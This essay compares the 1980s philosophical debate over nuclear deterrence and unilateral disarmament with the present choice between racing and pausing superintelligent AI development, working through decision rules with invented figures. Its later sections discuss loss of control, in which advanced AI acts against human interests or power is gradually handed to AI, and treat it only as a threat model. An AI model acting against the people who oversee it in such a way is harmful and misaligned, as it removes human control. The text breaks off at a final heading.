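# Racing or pausing AI development: what the nuclear deterrence and disarmament debate can teach

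## The two choices: deter or disarm, race or pause

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for most of the Cold War, and in the 1980s Western philosophers argued over whether one of them should give up its weapons even if the other did not. A state that kept its weapons risked nuclear war, and a state that gave them up risked being ruled by its rival. Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice. If they race to build AI far more capable than people, they may lose control of it. If they hold back, a rival may build it first and use it to dominate them. No one has reliable figures for how likely any of these disasters is.

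### The nuclear choice

The philosopher Douglas Lackey, in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, dates the revival of interest in nuclear policy to the first two years of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when the United States was preparing to place new missiles in Europe. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2023) recalls in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the American Catholic bishops joined the debate, accepting deterrence only as a stage on the way to disarmament. Jonathan Schell and Helen Caldicott wrote popular books calling for complete disarmament in the near term, and a group of philosophers argued with political scientists in a special issue of the journal *Ethics*.

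Hardly anyone objects in principle to two rivals disarming together, but mutual disarmament needs the rival's consent, and a state has to decide what to do while it waits. So the philosophers concentrated on unilateral disarmament, which a state can carry out by itself. Gregory Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack, or against nuclear blackmail that would end with its rival dominating the world. It also knows that retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race.

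Which way people leaned depended a good deal on which disaster they feared more, as Jeff McMahan (1986) observed in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. The popular form of the dispute was whether it was better to be "red", meaning under Soviet rule, or dead. McMahan thought this far too simple, because no policy offers a plain choice between Soviet rule and nuclear war. Each policy brings some chance of each. A table with policies as rows and disasters as columns sets this out:

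| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination by the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | W₁ | D₁ |
| Unilateral disarmament | W₂ | D₂ |

W₁ is the probability that a state that keeps its nuclear weapons ends up in a nuclear war, and D₁ is the probability that its rival comes to dominate it despite those weapons. W₂ and D₂ are the probabilities of war and domination for a state that has given up its weapons. All four probabilities must be defined over a period of time, and McMahan has in mind about thirty years.

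W₂ is not zero, since a disarmed state can still come under nuclear attack, but that war would be smaller. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) estimated that a two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack, so the two outcomes in the "war" column are not equally bad.

The two sides agreed on part of the table. McMahan, who argued for disarmament, granted that deterrence was very likely to prevent Soviet domination and that giving it up would make domination more likely, so D₂ is larger than D₁. They agreed less about war. McMahan held that disarming would make war less likely, but he acknowledged that many defenders of deterrence may believe that only the threat of retaliation keeps the Soviets from attacking. On that view, W₂ could even be larger than W₁.

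The two sides disagreed mainly about how likely and how bad each outcome would be. *The Ethics of the Bomb* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1990) gives the usual defence of deterrence, which is that all-out war would be worse than Soviet domination, but its probability under deterrence is very low, while disarming would create a much greater risk of domination. Opponents replied that the Soviet leaders were paranoid rather than expansionist, so the risk of domination after disarming (D₂) would also be small. They added that a nuclear war would harm people not yet born, who greatly outnumber the living, whereas Soviet rule might be temporary.

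A table with two rows can mislead by leaving out other options. McMahan concluded only that unilateral disarmament was better than deterrence as the United States then practised it. He left open the possibility that something else, such as a minimal arsenal meant solely to deter a nuclear attack, was better than either.

### Two rules for choosing

The most familiar way to use such a table is to compare expected losses. One multiplies the loss from each possible disaster by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the lower total. Suppose a traveller can drive to the airport by motorway or by back roads. On the motorway there is a 5 per cent chance of a jam that would make her miss a $600 flight. The back roads are slower but never jam, and there is an even chance that the cheap car park will be full when she arrives and she will pay $40 extra. Her expected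 loss is $30 by motorway and $20 by the back roads, so she should take the back roads. If the chance of a jam were 3 per cent, her expected loss by motorway would be $18, and she should take the motorway instead. To use the rule here, she must be able to estimate the chance of a jam precisely enough to tell 3 per cent from 5.

For the nuclear case, let domination count as one unit of badness and nuclear war as S units. S is the severity ratio: how many times worse the graver disaster is than the lesser one. Ignoring the difference between one-sided and two-sided wars, the expected losses are:

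- deterrence: S × W₁ + D₁
- unilateral disarmament: S × W₂ + D₂

Deterrence has the lower expected loss when S × (W₁ − W₂) is smaller than D₂ − D₁, that is, when disarming would raise the chance of domination by more than S times the amount it would lower the chance of war.

A small change in the chance of war can reverse the choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose war is 20 times as bad as domination, and disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of domination, for an expected loss of 0.40. Suppose also that deterrence carries a 1 per cent chance of domination. If the chance of war under deterrence is 1.5 per cent, the expected loss of deterrence is 0.31 and the state should keep its weapons. If that chance is 2.5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.51 and the state should disarm. Nobody in the 1980s could have said which of the two figures was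 closer to the truth. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, still calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain, so S is in doubt as well as the W's.

Strategists had relied on this kind of calculation for years. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vick (1983) considered its use suspect outside questions of money and suggested that treating some outcomes as infinitely bad comes closer to how people actually decide. But if both policies carry any chance of an infinitely bad war, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can no longer rank them.

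Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It does not use probabilities. Suppose a host is baking a cake for a guest he has never met. If he adds nuts, the worst outcome is that the guest has an allergy and dies, whereas if he leaves them out, it is a duller cake. Under maximin he leaves them out, however rare nut allergies are.

That seems sensible for cakes, but a guest who followed the same rule would stay at home, since the worst outcome of driving to dinner is a fatal crash and the worst outcome of staying in is a dull evening. In the nuclear table, maximin favours disarmament for anyone who thinks a two-sided nuclear war is worse than anything that could happen to a disarmed state, even if W₁ were one in a billion. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that looking only at the best and worst cases ignores how likely each one is. He wanted a principle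 that would use whatever information people have without assuming they have more.

### How much one can know about a probability

It helps to distinguish three grades of information that people can have. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) begins with two urns of black and white balls. Someone has counted the balls in one urn, so she knows the chance of drawing a black ball from it. She knows only that every ball in the other urn is black or white, which tells her nothing useful about the chance of drawing a black one.

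A case between these two matters more here. Suppose a friend looks into two sealed urns and tells her only that the left one has the larger share of black balls. She still cannot assign a probability to drawing black from either one. But if drawing black will cost her money, she knows to draw from the right urn, because ranking the probabilities is enough for that decision. The ranking is no longer enough if the losses differ. If a black ball from the right urn would cost her ten times as much as one from the left, she also needs to know how much more likely she is to draw black from the left.

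Decision theorists usually say a decision is made under risk when the probabilities are available, under uncertainty when they are partly or wholly missing, and sometimes under ignorance when there is no information about them. Probabilities are rarely truly known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only clear-cut cases are textbook examples with dice and coins that everyone assumes to be fair. In other cases, treating a probability as known is a simplification. It is reasonable for the failure rate of a machine part that engineers have used and recorded for years, but much less so for an expert's guess about a new kind of part.

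A nuclear war between superpowers is much more like the new part, because there has never been one and so there is no frequency to count. The long peace is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sagan compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, where having got this far doesn't prove that the ice will hold. Yet people in the 1980s had some evidence, such as known false alarms in the warning systems and long experience of how Soviet governments behaved. They could defend some rankings in the table, but not the numbers that an expected-loss calculation requires.

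According to Kavka, a great deal is at stake in a choice when the expected values of the options can be reliably calculated and differ enormously, or when they can't be reliably calculated but some of the possible outcomes differ enormously. The nuclear choice is of the second kind. Kavka, Lackey and McMahan all tried to decide it using comparisons rather than measurements. Kavka concluded in favor of deterrence, and the other two concluded against it.

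### The AI choice

The disasters feared in the AI debate start from superintelligence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Another danger is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human interests and people can no longer stop it. The AI need not be malicious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources they need. The worst result would be human extinction.

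Racing means developing the most capable AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level general AI. Pausing means halting or slowing the most advanced development, either alone (a unilateral pause) or by agreement with rivals (a mutual pause). Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter one another from any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, rather than race for dominance or halt voluntarily. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

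The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Such borrowing is common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who model an AI race partly on the nuclear arms race, while recognising that AI, unlike a bomb, has many uses.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the enemy as worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could come to think the same way and accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, some of whose scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of that would be acceptable, and Compton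 answered three in a million, so a 10 per cent risk is more than thirty thousand times the limit he gave.

Still, an official could accept that 10 per cent without believing the slogan. She might agree that extinction is far worse than Chinese domination and race anyway, because she thinks a pause would make domination nearly certain while barely reducing the danger from AI. This is also the standard defence of nuclear deterrence, that a smaller chance of the worse disaster is better than a larger chance of the lesser one. Both arguments depend on probabilities that officials have no past record to estimate from. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They also think that American talk of a race could push it into one, in which case her own choice would change the probabilities she was trying to estimate.

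People on every side of the AI debate still have to recommend something, as the philosophers of the 1980s did. How should a state decide whether to race or pause when nobody can estimate the numbers the decision depends on?

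## How philosophers compared deterrence and disarmament without known probabilities

Philosophers in the 1980s faced the same question about nuclear weapons, and some thought they could answer it without a number for every cell of the table. Lackey needed to know only whether one probability was more than fifteen times another. Kavka and McMahan judged which risks were larger. Robert Goodin did not trust any estimates of the risk of nuclear war, so he asked whether a policy could make such a war impossible.

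### Lackey's fifteen-to-one test

Lackey published his test in 1982 and summarised it three years later in *Immoral Risks*. His utilitarian test ranks policies by the total good and harm they do to everyone, and it measures harm by the number of people killed. Lackey compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under each policy, which was a war in which both sides fired if the United States kept its weapons, and a one-sided attack if it disarmed. He thought the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people, so deterrence could save lives on balance only if that war was more than fifteen times less likely than the one-sided attack.

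Suppose, using invented figures, that a disarmed United States has a 15 per cent chance of suffering a one-sided attack that would kill 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 million. If a two-sided war would kill 150 million, a 1 per cent chance of it also gives 1.5 million expected deaths, so deterrence leads to fewer expected deaths only if it keeps the chance of war below 1 per cent. If the chance of a one-sided attack is 3 per cent instead, deterrence has to keep the chance of war below 0.2 per cent.

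The test requires very little information. An official who does not know whether the chance of war under deterrence is 1 per cent or 5 per cent may still feel sure that it is more than a fifteenth of the chance of an attack on a disarmed country. Lackey felt sure of this, and he concluded that deterrence as the United States practised it was wrong on utilitarian grounds.

Multiplying deaths by their probability assumes that a small chance of many deaths is as bad as a large chance of a few, if the expected number of deaths is the same. Lackey supports this with the example of a dictator who holds a hundred prisoners. He can execute one prisoner chosen by lot, or he can draw a number from 0 to 99 and execute all of them if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1 per cent chance of dying either way, and so has little self-interested reason to prefer one lottery to the other. That seems right for the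 prisoners' own prospects, but it doesn't settle whether killing everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which matters a great deal if a nuclear war could end the human race.

A defender of deterrence can accept the arithmetic but reject Lackey's judgement about the ratio. She might say that war is very unlikely under deterrence, while a Soviet attack on a disarmed West is nearly certain. If she puts the chance of that attack at 90 per cent, deterrence passes the test as long as the chance of war is below 6 per cent.

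Lackey took this reply seriously. In a review of the philosopher Anthony Kenny's book on deterrence, he complained that Kenny dwelt on how terrible nuclear war would be and never really answered the people who thought it unlikely. Kenny held that nobody knows the probabilities, whereas Lackey preferred to argue at length that the estimates favouring deterrence were false.

In a note to *Immoral Risks*, for instance, Lackey asks whether anyone can honestly believe that superpower deterrence could last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe, given how nations have swung between rationality and irrationality. Someone who answers no is in effect putting the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year or more, which comes to at least 0.3 per cent over thirty years. People can agree on this minimum without agreeing on an estimate, but it isn't enough to condemn deterrence. If the chance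 of war were 0.3 per cent, deterrence would still pass the fifteen-to-one test for anyone who put the chance of a one-sided attack above 4.5 per cent.

Russell Hardin and Kavka criticised Lackey's 1982 article the following year in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which had published it. Lackey (1983) replied in the same issue with *Disarmament Revisited*. He still held his conclusion in 1985, but acknowledged in a note that his summary counted only lives, while many people also worried that disarming would expose the country to nuclear blackmail. He had discussed blackmail and other effects in the original article and in a later book.

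Leaving out Soviet domination can change the result. Suppose deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of a two-sided war and disarming carries a 15 per cent chance of a one-sided attack, with the same death tolls as before. Expected deaths are then 3 million under deterrence and 1.5 million under disarmament, so disarmament is clearly better. Now suppose someone regards Soviet domination as equivalent to 5 million deaths and thinks disarming would raise its chance by 40 percentage points. That adds the equivalent of 2 million deaths to disarmament, for a total of 3.5 million, and deterrence becomes the better choice. Applying the test to both disasters requires a severity ratio and an estimate of the risk of domination, which Lackey's comparison had seemed to make unnecessary.

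### Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle

Kavka argued that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even when retaliating would be wrong, because the intention may prevent the attack. This holds only if forming the intention does much more good than harm, and Kavka admitted that he still had to show this for nuclear weapons. He tried to do so in a 1980 paper, which he later revised for *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*.

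He saw the choice as between a smaller risk of nuclear war, the graver disaster, and a greater risk of domination by the rival, the lesser one. He thought neither the expected-loss rule nor maximin could plausibly handle such a choice.

Kavka described the choice between deterrence and disarmament as one made under two-dimensional uncertainty. In the definition McMahan quotes from him, the person choosing has no reliable numbers for the values or probabilities of the outcomes, but is confident that she can rank the outcomes by both. Without those numbers, she cannot calculate an expected loss. She can apply maximin, but she would then be ignoring what she knows about which disaster is more likely.

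For such cases Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is to choose the option that minimizes the probability that any disaster occurs. Suppose a family needs its savings next year to pay for an operation. If they keep the money at home, a burglar might take all of it. If they put it in the local bank, the bank might fail and pay back only a fifth. Burglaries are rarer in their town than bank failures, though nobody has figures for either. Maximin favours the bank, since losing four-fifths of the money is better than losing all of it. Kavka's principle favours keeping the money at home, because either loss would mean no operation and a loss is less likely there.

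The principle seems sensible here because both losses have the same result. If a failed bank paid back nine-tenths of the money and the family could borrow the rest, a bank failure would no longer be a disaster, and the principle would favour the bank. So whether the principle is sensible depends a good deal on where one draws the line between a disaster and a misfortune, and on how much the disasters differ from one another.

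Applying the principle to nuclear weapons requires judging which policy is more likely to avoid both war and domination. Kavka believed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarming, so he concluded that deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both disasters and was therefore permissible on utilitarian grounds. He accepted that deterrence also carried the greater risk of war, the worse disaster.

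If no state suffers both disasters, the chance of some disaster is W₁ + D₁ under deterrence and W₂ + D₂ under disarmament. Kavka's principle favours the policy with the smaller total, which is equivalent to comparing expected losses with a severity ratio of 1, where war and domination count as equally bad. Suppose deterrence carries a 10 per cent chance of war and no chance of domination, while disarmament carries an 11 per cent chance of domination and no chance of war. Kavka's principle then favours deterrence. But if war is twenty times as bad as domination, and domination counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 2 under deterrence and only 0.11 under disarmament.

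Kavka replies that nobody under two-dimensional uncertainty has the figures 10, 11 and 20. But a person without those figures can still know more than which of the two disasters is worse. If she is sure that a war that might end humanity is many times worse than Soviet rule, a decision rule that uses only the ranking ignores some of what she knows.

Kavka also limited the principle. McMahan reports that Kavka conceded that if nuclear war under deterrence were highly probable, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and minimizing the disaster would matter more. So the chooser needs some idea of how large the risk of war is, as well as how it compares with the risk of domination. Kavka thought the risk of war was low.

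By 1987, Kavka was defending only a minimum deterrence policy, which he considered far better, on utilitarian grounds, than either superpower's existing policy. He compared minimum deterrence with unilateral disarmament, leaving aside the complications that other nuclear states would introduce.

Kavka sometimes could not even rank versions of deterrence by how likely they were to work. One proposal, which he called Scrupulous Retaliation, threatened only limited strikes on military and economic targets far from cities. No one knew whether this milder threat would deter less well. Kavka thought the leaders of his day were cautious enough for it to work, but deterrence also had to work against less cautious leaders who might come to power later. Democracies might be slow to recognise such leaders, as they had been with Hitler. If a milder threat made war more likely, it might even increase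 the danger to the enemy civilians it was meant to spare. He therefore preferred the policy that would work in the widest range of circumstances, unless an alternative had clear moral advantages.

### McMahan's argument for disarming

McMahan's 1986 argument for unilateral disarmament has six premises, followed by a conclusion:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and allied countries, and for people everywhere else, including the Soviet Union.
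2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. The present policy of deterrence is very likely to prevent domination, but it has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
4. Replacing it with a non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely. It would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war.
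5. The other bad effects of the change would not be enough to tip the balance.
6. A policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a significantly less bad one. This holds provided that the rise is not significantly greater than the fall, and that other side effects do not outweigh the gain.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the present policy of deterrence.

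Because of premise 6, McMahan doesn't need to know how many times worse war would be than domination. If that ratio is S, an expected-loss calculation favors disarmament when the rise in the chance of domination is less than S times the fall in the chance of war. If the rise is no greater than the fall, this is true for any S above 1. A higher ratio still helps his argument because it justifies accepting a larger rise in the chance of domination. That is why he includes future generations in premise 1, although he could argue that war is worse even for people already alive.

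His case for premises 3 and 4 starts with the ways deterrence could lead to war. Each superpower was building weapons able to destroy the other's missiles, which gave both a reason to strike first. They were also competing to develop new, destabilising technologies. Either might launch its missiles because of a false alarm. Their example encouraged other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and decades of threatening each other with annihilation kept up the fear and hatred most likely to start a war.

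A disarmed United States could not launch a first strike, and the Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy with a first strike of its own. An accidental Soviet launch would bring no retaliation, so it could not escalate. McMahan also expected disarmament to slow the technological competition, discourage the spread of nuclear weapons and reassure Soviet leaders, who might then make deep cuts to their own arsenal.

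McMahan defines nuclear war as an extensive use of nuclear weapons that causes widespread destruction. He therefore does not count a case in which the Soviet Union used its nuclear monopoly to threaten or bomb a few American cities until the country surrendered. He treats such limited strikes as part of the harms of Soviet domination. He grants that disarming might significantly increase the chance of nuclear blackmail if Soviet aims were aggressive, but he thinks the Soviets would still have reasons to hold back. The United States would almost certainly try to rearm, other countries might build arsenals out of fear, and the Soviets would have enormous trouble governing a large and hostile population.

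McMahan admits that it is "a matter of speculation" how much more likely domination would become. He says only that it is hard to believe the chance of domination would rise by significantly more than the chance of war would fall. This is the weakest step in the argument, as he partly acknowledges when he explains why he needs premise 3. If war is very unlikely under deterrence, disarming can't reduce its chance by much, but the chance of domination could rise by a lot. If the chance of war is 2 per cent, for example, disarming can reduce it by at most 2 percentage points, so a 10-point rise in the chance of domination would make premise 4 false.

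The main objection to premise 5 is that, without American nuclear weapons to fear, the Soviet Union might be more willing to start a conventional war by invading Western Europe. McMahan replies that a defender can deter an invasion by making sure it would fail. NATO's European members alone had a much larger combined economy than the Soviet Union and its allies, and together with the United States they could afford the forces to do this. He adds that people who call modern conventional war almost as terrible as nuclear war should expect the prospect of conventional war to deter almost as well.

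### The second ranking

Kavka's principle threatens McMahan's sixth premise, because it can favour deterrence even where deterrence is more likely to end in the worse disaster. McMahan's reply is that Kavka has not shown that deterrence is the policy more likely to avoid disaster. Kavka compares the chance of war under deterrence with the chance of domination after disarming. These may well be the larger risk of each policy, but each policy has another risk too, and the principle is about the total. Some invented probabilities make the gap visible:

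| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination by the rival | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Unilateral disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Suppose the chance of war under deterrence is 10 per cent and the chance of domination under disarmament is 12 per cent. War is then the less likely of the two, as Kavka assumes. But if the overall chance of disaster is 15 per cent under deterrence and 13 per cent under disarmament, then under his own principle, disarming is the better choice.

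To guarantee the result he wants from rankings alone, Kavka must also assume that war after disarming is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. In the table it is less likely, at 1 per cent against 5. Swapping those two figures would give deterrence a total of 11 per cent and disarmament a total of 17. Deterrence has the lower total whenever both rankings hold, whatever the exact probabilities.

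McMahan doubts the added ranking because he thinks a full nuclear war is very unlikely once one side has disarmed. He also notes that some of the strongest supporters of nuclear weapons had claimed that even minor weaknesses in the American position could give the Soviets a psychological advantage and let them coerce the United States into surrendering. Anyone who believes this cannot also say that the risk of domination under deterrence is negligible.

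This depends partly on how McMahan classifies the outcomes. Suppose that 4 of the 12 percentage points for domination under disarmament cover cases where the Soviets force a surrender by bombing a few cities. Someone who counts these attacks as nuclear war, as Lackey's comparison might suggest, would put the risks under disarmament at 5 per cent for war and 8 per cent for domination. Kavka's added ranking now holds, because war under disarmament is as likely as domination under deterrence. But his original ranking fails, because the 10 per cent risk of war under deterrence is higher than the 8 per cent risk of domination under disarmament. The total risk under disarmament is still 13 per cent, because only the classification has changed.

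But Kavka may not need both rankings. Suppose deterrence carries a 3 per cent chance of war and a 2 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 30 per cent chance of domination. The added ranking fails because war under disarmament is less likely than domination under deterrence, yet the total chance of disaster is only 5 per cent under deterrence, compared with 31 per cent under disarmament. A person could believe that domination after disarming is more likely than both dangers of deterrence combined, without having a figure for any of them. That would be enough for Kavka's conclusion, but it is a stronger belief than the one he started from, and he would have to defend it.

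McMahan concedes that if domination after disarming were close to certain, as many people believed, it might be rational to keep the weapons even where premise 6 favours giving them up. Keeping them would leave some hope of avoiding both disasters.

The two principles are also closer than the dispute suggests, because both compare how much disarming would raise the chance of domination with how much it would lower the chance of war. Kavka's principle favours the policy with the lower total chance of disaster, which is deterrence exactly when the rise is greater than the fall. Premise 6 favours disarming unless the rise is significantly greater. In the table of invented probabilities, disarming raises the chance of domination by 7 points and lowers the chance of war by 9, so both principles favour it. If the rise were 10 points, they could conflict, because 10 is more than 9 but perhaps not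 significantly more. If it were 30 points, Kavka's principle would favour deterrence and premise 6 would not support McMahan's case for disarming.

Kavka and McMahan disagreed at least as much about the risks as about the rule for weighing them. They also had different policies in mind, since McMahan was attacking deterrence as the United States practised it and Kavka, by 1987, was defending only minimum deterrence. McMahan thought that moving to a minimal arsenal might be better than existing policy in some respects and worse in none. He also thought the Soviet response to such a move would be evidence of how the Soviet Union would react to full disarmament.

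### Goodin on making nuclear war impossible

The political philosopher Robert Goodin wanted to stop arguing about probabilities altogether. In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1995), a chapter first published as an article in 1985, he disputes the conventional advice to accept uncertainty and learn to live with it. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, for example, had urged people to keep reducing the likelihood of war even though they could not remove the possibility. Goodin replies that people should not give up on certainty where they can reasonably seek it.

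The chapter is from Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, which defends utilitarian thinking as a guide for governments more than for private life. He argues for setting probabilities aside when the possible harm is virtually infinite or when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. Either reason is sufficient, and he thinks both apply to all-out nuclear war. He argues that policymakers should then ask whether their actions make such a war impossible, possible or certain. They have a strong duty not to make it certain and, if they can, to make it impossible.

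This reasoning is useful only if people can tell which actions would make all-out war inevitable or impossible, and Goodin thinks they can. He argues that a superpower that launches nuclear weapons at the other's homeland makes all-out war inevitable, because few people could refrain from hitting back and the attack would probably wreck the communications leaders would need to stop a counterstrike. So neither side should ever strike first. All-out war between the superpowers becomes impossible if both disarm. Goodin claims that it also becomes impossible if only one disarms, provided that its remaining forces are purely defensive, because the armed superpower would have nothing to fear from its rival and would not want to destroy what it hoped to conquer.

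This also avoids a problem with expected-loss calculations, which cannot rank two policies when both carry some chance of an infinitely bad war. If disarmament removes that chance entirely, it is better than any policy that leaves even a tiny chance.

Goodin calls all-out war "impossible" if no credible sequence of events leads to it from the present world. He allows that the remaining nuclear power might still use a few weapons, to back up a threat or to stop its rival from rearming. He assumes that there are only two large arsenals, and that the armed superpower is at least minimally rational and not bent on genocide. With more than two arsenals, every state but one would have to disarm, and Goodin, citing Hardin's 1983 article, notes that each would hold out in the hope of being the one that kept its weapons.

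Other scholars tested these assumptions at a conference in Aspen. Marc Trachtenberg pointed out that the United States was far ahead in atomic weapons around 1950 and regarded itself as a humane country, yet would almost certainly have dropped every bomb it had on the Soviet Union if war had broken out. Goodin answered that the Americans had contemplated this only in response to an overwhelming Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which a country with purely defensive forces could not launch. Colin Gray objected that people are not very good at spotting mad leaders far in advance, and that rebuilding a country's defences might take a decade. Goodin thought that no such leader could start a nuclear war on the first day in office, and that other weapons might deter such a leader.

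Goodin's answer to Gray reintroduces probabilities. He says that long and sad experience gives us a fairly good basis for recognising dangerous rulers before they can do much harm. This is a judgement about how likely we are to recognise them in time, and if we can fail, all-out war after disarming is unlikely rather than impossible. Goodin recognises that credibility comes in degrees, which one could convert into ordinary probabilities, but he wants to consider only the limiting case, in which no path to war has any credibility at all. A defender of deterrence can therefore answer him by describing one credible path to war, however improbable.

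Lackey agreed with Goodin about disarmament but thought the argument proved too much. By the same logic, he argued, people should clear their homes of every potentially lethal object so that they could not commit murder. Goodin accepted that handguns should go but would let people keep kitchen knives, because long experience with knives in the home supports a reliable estimate of how often people kill with them. Experience with nuclear weapons has been far too short for such an estimate. Goodin would use probabilities wherever there was a record to base them on.

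Goodin still had to address domination, which disarmament might make more likely. If "more" and "less" risk of nuclear war are meaningless, a state can't accept a little more of that risk in exchange for a little less risk of tyranny. It can only choose whether to leave all-out war possible. By disarming, it fully achieves the goal of avoiding all-out war, and its conventional forces may still give it some protection against tyrants. If it keeps its weapons, it gives up that goal and can at most achieve all its others. Disarmament is therefore the better choice if avoiding all-out war matters at least as much as all the state's other goals combined, so Goodin doesn't have to show that it matters fifteen or twenty times as much.

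A state that keeps nuclear weapons has not given up on avoiding war, and may avoid it for a very long time. Goodin's comparison treats a state that will almost certainly stay at peace the same as one that will probably be at war within a year, because war is possible for both. This is justified only if nobody can tell the two apart, and even people who distrust every published estimate of nuclear risk usually can.

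## Redrawing the nuclear table for AI

The AI debate needs a larger table than the one philosophers used in the 1980s, which had two policies and two disasters. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: people could lose control of the AI, a rival could win, or the race could start a war. A state can race, threaten to sabotage its rival's projects, pause alone, or pause by agreement. Nobody knows how probable each disaster is under each policy, so the table's twelve cells describe how it could come about.

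| Policy | Extinction through loss of control | Domination by the rival | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Either side builds superintelligence in a hurry and loses control of it | The rival wins the race | The side that is losing attacks before the other can finish |
| Sabotage deterrence | A project escapes sabotage and its builders lose control of the AI | The rival's project escapes sabotage and succeeds | An attack on a data centre escalates |
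| Unilateral pause | The rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it | The rival builds it and keeps control | The pausing state takes fright at the rival's lead and attacks |
| Mutual pause | Someone cheats, or the pause ends before anyone knows how to build it safely | The rival cheats and gets ahead | One side suspects cheating and attacks |

Domination seems most likely if a state pauses alone, and loss of control seems least likely while a mutual pause holds. It is much less clear whether racing or a unilateral pause carries the greater risk of extinction.

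### The nuclear counterparts

Each cell has a rough match in the nuclear debate. W₁ and D₁ are the chances of war and domination under deterrence, and W₂ and D₂ are their chances after unilateral disarmament.

| AI policy and its nuclear counterpart | Match for loss of control | Match for domination | Match for great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: keeping nuclear weapons | Nuclear war despite deterrence (W₁) | Domination despite deterrence (D₁) | A first strike by a side that fears losing its missiles (part of W₁) |
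| Sabotage deterrence: preventive strikes on a weapons programme | War with weapons that the strikes failed to stop | The rival gets the bomb anyway and dominates | The strikes themselves start a war |
| Unilateral pause: unilateral disarmament | Nuclear war after disarming (W₂) | Domination after disarming (D₂) | The rival attacks to stop the disarmed state from rearming (part of W₂) |
| Mutual pause: mutual disarmament | War after both sides rearm | The rival hides some weapons and uses them for blackmail | A dispute over hidden weapons leads to fighting |

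Loss of control takes the place that nuclear war held in the 1980s as the graver disaster, though the two could look very different. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI dangers with a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a slower way to lose control, in which people gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors are doing the same.

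Racing takes the place of deterrence because its defenders accept more of the graver risk to reduce the lesser one. Historically, racing is closer to the early attempt to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which Hendrycks and colleagues say gave way to mutual assured destruction. They model MAIM on that standoff, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards. The paper compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

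The "domination" column looks the same in both tables, but a state that pauses AI development still has its nuclear weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a nuclear arsenal can deter even an enemy with overwhelming conventional forces if enough of it would survive a first strike. A rival with superintelligence would probably have to neutralise that threat before it could impose its will, perhaps by finding every submarine or building a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If he is right, pausing unilaterally is much safer than disarming unilaterally would have been.

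Doubts about nuclear arsenals also make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state has reason to keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice if it merely suspects that a rival can find them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States.

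### One builder is enough

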